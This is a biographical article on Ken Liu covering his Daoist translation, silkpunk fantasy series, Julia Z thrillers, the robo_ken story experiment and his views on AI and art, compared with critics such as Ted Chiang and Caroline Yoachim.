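Liu's next major translation was of the *Dao De Jing*, a short, cryptic work of Chinese philosophy and one of the founding texts of Daoism. It is more than two thousand years old and traditionally attributed to a sage called Laozi. According to an online encyclopedia entry on Liu, he turned to the book for solace during the COVID-19 pandemic, disturbed to see people respond to a threat to all humanity with finger-pointing, jingoism and xenophobia. Its distrust of force and its advice that rulers interfere as little as possible probably appealed to him. He published his version in 2024 as *Laozi's Dao De Jing: A New Interpretation for a Transformative Time*, and has since drawn on Daoism when talking about AI.

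Liu had translated fiction largely to find English readers for writers he admired, but Laozi's *Dao De Jing* already had many English versions, including one by Le Guin. Liu also couldn't consult the author, as he had with Liu Cixin and Ma Boyong. Scholars disagree about what many of the lines mean and even about whether Laozi existed, so a translator has to commit to a reading that nobody can confirm. The print edition of Liu's version is called an interpretation, but the audiobook is subtitled *A Plain Translation*.

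## Full-time writing, screen adaptations and views on AI

Liu became a full-time writer sometime between 2017 and 2020, after publishing the first two volumes of his fantasy series, *The Dandelion Dynasty*. He told Manifold that the whole series took him twelve years. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the first volume, *The Grace of Kings*, came out in 2015 and *The Wall of Storms* a year later. Readers then waited until 2021 for *The Veiled Throne*, and the last volume, *Speaking Bones*, followed in 2022. *The Veiled Throne* has more than 1,000 pages, according to Kirkus Reviews, which praised its worldbuilding and singled out a cooking contest between two restaurants.

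### Engineers instead of wizards

The series takes place in an invented country called Dara. In the first volume, two men rebel together against a tyrant and then become rivals. Liu retells the Chu-Han Contention, a war between two former allies after the fall of China's Qin dynasty, though Harvard Magazine also found traces of Achilles and Odysseus in his warlords. In the later volumes, nomads called the Lyucu invade on fire-breathing animals, with lasting consequences for both peoples.

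Liu told the magazine Guernica that he had always wanted to read a fantasy whose heroes are "not wizards, but engineers". He said every society has practised engineering since the Stone Age, long before anyone practised science. He thinks engineers work much as poets do, by learning their predecessors' techniques and combining them in new ways. Having engineers as heroes also affects the plot. Other people can copy and improve their machines, so new inventions in Dara keep changing how armies fight and how society supports them.

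Liu calls the technology in these books "silkpunk" and describes it as a language. Its vocabulary is the materials available in ancient East Asia, such as silk, bamboo, paper, feathers and animal sinew, and its grammar comes from East Asian philosophies of harmony between artificial and natural things. In the second volume, the people of Dara discover electricity by rubbing silk against a glass rod. They call it the silkmotic force and build engines that run on it.

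To convince himself that the machines would work, Liu built self-propelled ones out of Lego, 3D-printed small airships to choreograph the battles, and wired circuits based on electrostatic experiments from the 17th and 18th centuries. He also searched patent databases, which he knew from his legal work, for inventions that had never succeeded in the real world.

He also has a larger aim, to imagine a modern society with East Asian roots. In The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI*, he said that people usually trace modernity from Greece and Rome through the Enlightenment to America, and that even its scientific vocabulary is Greek and Latin. Dara isn't purely East Asian, though. Its programmable machines combine ancient Chinese looms with the temple devices of Heron of Alexandria, who was Greek. Liu seems comfortable with the mixture and told Harvard Magazine that the story is "very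 American".

Liu drew at least one plot device from the law. Dara chooses its officials by a three-day examination that tests reasoning, persuasion and three-dimensional geometry, and exhausted candidates leave on stretchers. Harvard Magazine reports that Liu based it on the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers. "I wrote it like a battle scene," he said. Imperial China also chose officials by examination, so such a test fits the setting anyway, but the candidates' suffering probably comes from the bar exam.

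### On screen

Netflix adapted Liu's story "Good Hunting" in 2019 for the first season of *Love, Death + Robots*, an animated anthology series. In 2022 the streaming service AMC+ released *Pantheon*, an animated series that Craig Silverstein developed from linked stories by Liu about people whose minds live on as software. Liu had been writing about uploaded minds since his first published story, "Carthaginian Rose". According to Liu's website, another story, "The Regular", is in development as a television series.

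### Julia Z and the third collection

In October 2025, Saga Press published *All That We See or Seem*, the first of Liu's near-future thrillers about a hacker called Julia Z. Julia became notorious at fourteen as the "orphan hacker" and now lives quietly in a Boston suburb. A lawyer named Piers asks her to find his missing wife, Elli. According to *Lightspeed*'s book review, Elli is an "oneirofex", an artist who uses AI to create dreams that a whole audience shares. A criminal known as the Prince says he has her, and wants Piers to return something she stole from him.

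Publishers Weekly called *All That We See or Seem* a "dazzling near-future mystery", and the novel was a finalist for the Locus Award for best science-fiction novel. Liu told Harvardwood that the character Julia came to him during the pandemic, while he was reading the *Dao De Jing*, and said he was "worried about the wrong things".

The second Julia Z novel, *What Birds Have Vanished*, is due in spring 2027, according to *Spring Spring Spring!*, a 2026 issue of Liu's newsletter. His website already lists it beside the first.

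His third collection, *The Passing of the Dragon and Other Stories*, came out in September 2026. Its fifteen stories share a question, which Liu puts as "what does it mean to talk and listen?" Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, gave it four stars out of five and found it more accessible than some of the heavier prose Liu had worked on. In his newsletter *October Reads* (2026), Liu quoted two favourable newspaper reviews. Jamie Buxton of the Daily Mail called the book "uninhibitedly brainy", and Stuart Kelly of The Scotsman wrote that Liu is "neither a Luddite nor a Utopian". Liu had reason to select favourable reviews, but Eden's independent review was also positive.

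Liu also teaches creative writing to graduate students, consults, and gives talks on subjects from AI and art to the mathematics of origami. He sells signed books through an online shop that his daughter helps him stock. In 2015 he said he was nowhere near supporting a family by writing and translating, but in October 2026 he told his subscribers he was grateful to "make a living telling stories". His talks and consulting presumably add to his income.

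### Robo_ken

Much of what Liu says about AI goes back to an experiment in 2020. He told Uncanny Magazine that the pandemic had left him unable to write fiction for months. Two weeks before another deadline, he built a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and named it robo_ken. He trained it on all his own fiction and nothing else. He explained that a larger collection of text would "complicate the copyright status of the result", adding that he is a lawyer.

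Robo_ken learned to predict one letter at a time and had no concept of words or plot. After five days of training, it produced sentences such as "They looked for him, imitating our belly." Liu was disappointed at first, but then he noticed that its most coherent lines sounded like slightly twisted advice, and he built a story around them.

The story, *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know*, is an obituary for an AI that criticized other AIs, followed by the AI's list of advice. About 10% of the final text came from robo_ken, mostly in the list. Liu himself wrote the gibberish that the story attributes to a machine, by exaggerating robo_ken's oddities and banging on the keyboard. His favourite line, which robo_ken produced and he left unchanged, is "I never expected to sell my rational numbers."

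Liu thinks writers should disclose in detail how they use AI. On Manifold he called a label saying only that a work "uses some AI" meaningless. He wants authors to say, for example, whether AI adjusted their sentences to fit a style, or which AI-written passages they rewrote, so that readers can judge how much of a work comes from a person with something to say. Authors needn't mention spell-checking, since everyone can assume it.

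Liu comes fairly close to his own standard. In his account of robo_ken, he gives the share of machine text, says where most of it is and identifies one untouched line, but he doesn't mark the rest. When Literary Hub reprinted the story in September 2026, it included a link above the text to an interview about how he wrote it. Liu told The Star that he never drafts with AI because it doesn't interest him, but that he uses it as a "crude beta reader", or test reader for unfinished work.

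### The noematograph

In April 2025 the online magazine Big Think published Liu's essay "The Cinematograph and the Noematograph". The cinematograph was an early film camera, and *noema* is Greek for a thought. In Liu's summary, the essay argues that generative AI, which produces text and images, is a "subjectivity-capturing machine" that could transform human art.

Liu has compared AI with early film in several interviews. He says early filmmakers recorded stage plays, and film became interesting only when filmmakers worked out how to tell stories in ways the stage couldn't. In his view, using AI to write novels or make movies is like filming a play, and he finds the results "incredibly boring". He thinks the important question is what people will make with AI that they couldn't make without it, and he told The Star that the answer may take decades.

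In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom* (2026), Liu called neural networks a camera for decisions. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing, and he thinks it picks up traces of the intentions and imagination that people put into their words. An artist could presumably work with these recorded decisions as a film editor works with footage.

Liu has few examples so far. The best comes from his students, who trained one language model on CNN transcripts and another on Fox News transcripts. They then traced a path of related words from "Mexico" to "America" through each model so that viewers could compare how the two channels connect the same ideas.

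He has also noticed that people enjoy making things with AI but are seldom interested in what others have made with it. Someone might ask for a film of their favourite novel with their favourite actors, but nobody else would want to watch it. Liu concludes that interaction may be the medium's real strength. This is a problem for the comparison with cinema, since films found huge audiences who had no part in making them.

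Liu told ChinaTalk that for everything he says, there are ten things he has decided not to say. People have trained models on his interviews, and he thinks the results sound "nothing like me", because the interviews leave out what he rejected. In his novel, Julia avoids this problem by building her own AI, Talos, on hardware she controls. She can trust it with everything she keeps from other people, so it can show her what she is like. Liu calls this kind of AI an "egolet", and doubts that anyone would give a large company the data to make one.

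### Control and consent

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is much less hopeful. He argued in *The New Yorker* in 2024 that artists make choices that are alien to AI. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said that a writer's medium is sentences, and that he can't imagine a technology that would give writers more control over them. This undermines the camera comparison, at least for writing, because photographers have much to control. Chiang expects generative AI to matter about as much to creative writing as scanography, art made with digital scanners, does to visual art.

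Liu told ChinaTalk that typing a prompt and taking what comes back involves "no craft". But he expects artists to get controls, like the settings on a camera, that let them steer a model more precisely. He hasn't said how such controls would work for prose.

Chiang allows that writers might do something interesting by using language models to write about language models. "50 Things" is close to that, since it uses machine-generated text in a story about a machine, and the students' project is about how models connect words. Liu's best examples therefore fit within the niche Chiang describes. To show that the medium has wider uses, Liu would need an example that isn't about AI.

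Caroline M. Yoachim, who has written stories with Liu, objects to the comparison on different grounds. In *The Art That Doesn’t Yet Exist*, published in Uncanny Magazine, she accepts that photography worried painters too, but argues that early cameras didn't depend on other artists' work. She calls AI generators "collage-cameras pre-loaded with other people's photographs". She would not object on these grounds to a generator if the artists whose work went into it had agreed and been paid.

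Liu doesn't answer this objection in his interviews on AI and art. Robo_ken would pass Yoachim's test, since Liu was the only author involved. However, he said he trained it that way out of legal caution about the result, and didn't mention fairness to other writers. The experiment also shows why companies want so much text. Liu told The Star that one author's collected works are not enough to train a coherent model. A generator that met Yoachim's conditions would need permission from a very large number of people.

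### People as machines

Liu told ChinaTalk that the real danger of AI is that "humans will start treating other humans as machines", and he thinks most public debate wrongly concentrates on machines replacing humans. Factories treated assembly-line workers as machines by taking away their judgment and making them repeat one motion, and call centres do the same by making employees read from a script. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), a conversation with the novelist and historian Ada Palmer, Liu said that once a company has reduced a job to a script, it can easily "throw the human out and put in a language model".

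In *All That We See or Seem*, AI-generated material is everywhere, so work by real people becomes more valuable and criminals have a reason to force people to produce it. The plot draws on the scam centres of the Thai-Burmese border region, where traffickers hold workers captive. Liu also worries about AI assistants that ask for access to email and calendars, because he thinks they turn users into agents who gather data for the companies.

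The explanation works well for call centres but less well for other jobs. Liu told The Star that AI is replacing many junior programmers, whose work was never scripted as call-centre work is. He had thought of programming as a secure career when he started 25 years earlier.

Liu acknowledges that artists will lose their livelihoods to AI. He compared them to the engravers who copied paintings onto printing plates by hand until photography displaced them. He called the engravers great artists and said "we will face a difficult transition today too". On Manifold, he predicted that machines will take over many jobs producing art that gives people exactly what they expect, such as formulaic romances.

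Liu responds that society has chosen to support artists through the market and could choose differently. He would give people an income and help them find a purpose, and he called keeping machines out so that people can go on working like machines "a terrible answer". He didn't say who would pay for this or how, and an illustrator who loses commissions this year needs an income before society has reorganized. Liu can also be quick to assume that formulaic work is meaningless to the person doing it, when someone who writes formulaic romances may enjoy it.

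### Intelligence without wisdom

Liu's opinion of the models themselves has risen. In a Manifold episode released in February 2025, he said he wasn't interested in arguing over whether they were intelligent. He called the technology a "very fancy, shiny toy" and expected language models to plateau. That November he told The Star that it was inaccurate to dismiss them as fancy auto-complete, and that some of AI's insights into how proteins fold were original. By the ChinaTalk interview he considered AI "clearly intelligent" but "not conscious", and thought it nonsensical to deny the intelligence of something that can write essays and pass the bar exam.

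By late 2026, AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. They could also often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The plateau Liu expected had not arrived, although he never said when it would.

He still thinks language models can't be wise, for a reason he draws from Daoism. Laozi wrote that the name that can be spoken is not the name that endures. Liu takes this to mean that language is only a trace of reality, like the tracks a dragon leaves behind. In his view, a language model learns only from that trace, without access to reality itself.

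Liu would probably say that readers of Laozi, who also have only his words, can test them against their own lives. He said that Laozi's line about the path sounds like mystical nonsense until you apply it to your own experience. As an example, he described his early years as a writer, when he had looked for a path to success and found none. Many newer models also learn from images and sound, but Liu doesn't think this is enough either. He told The Star that AI models work only with "pixels, numbers and letters", while artists draw on a collective unconscious that all humans share.

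Liu doesn't rule out a conscious machine. He believes human consciousness has a purely material basis, so other hardware could in principle reproduce it. He told Manifold that if that ever happens, he would love to read a novel by a toaster.
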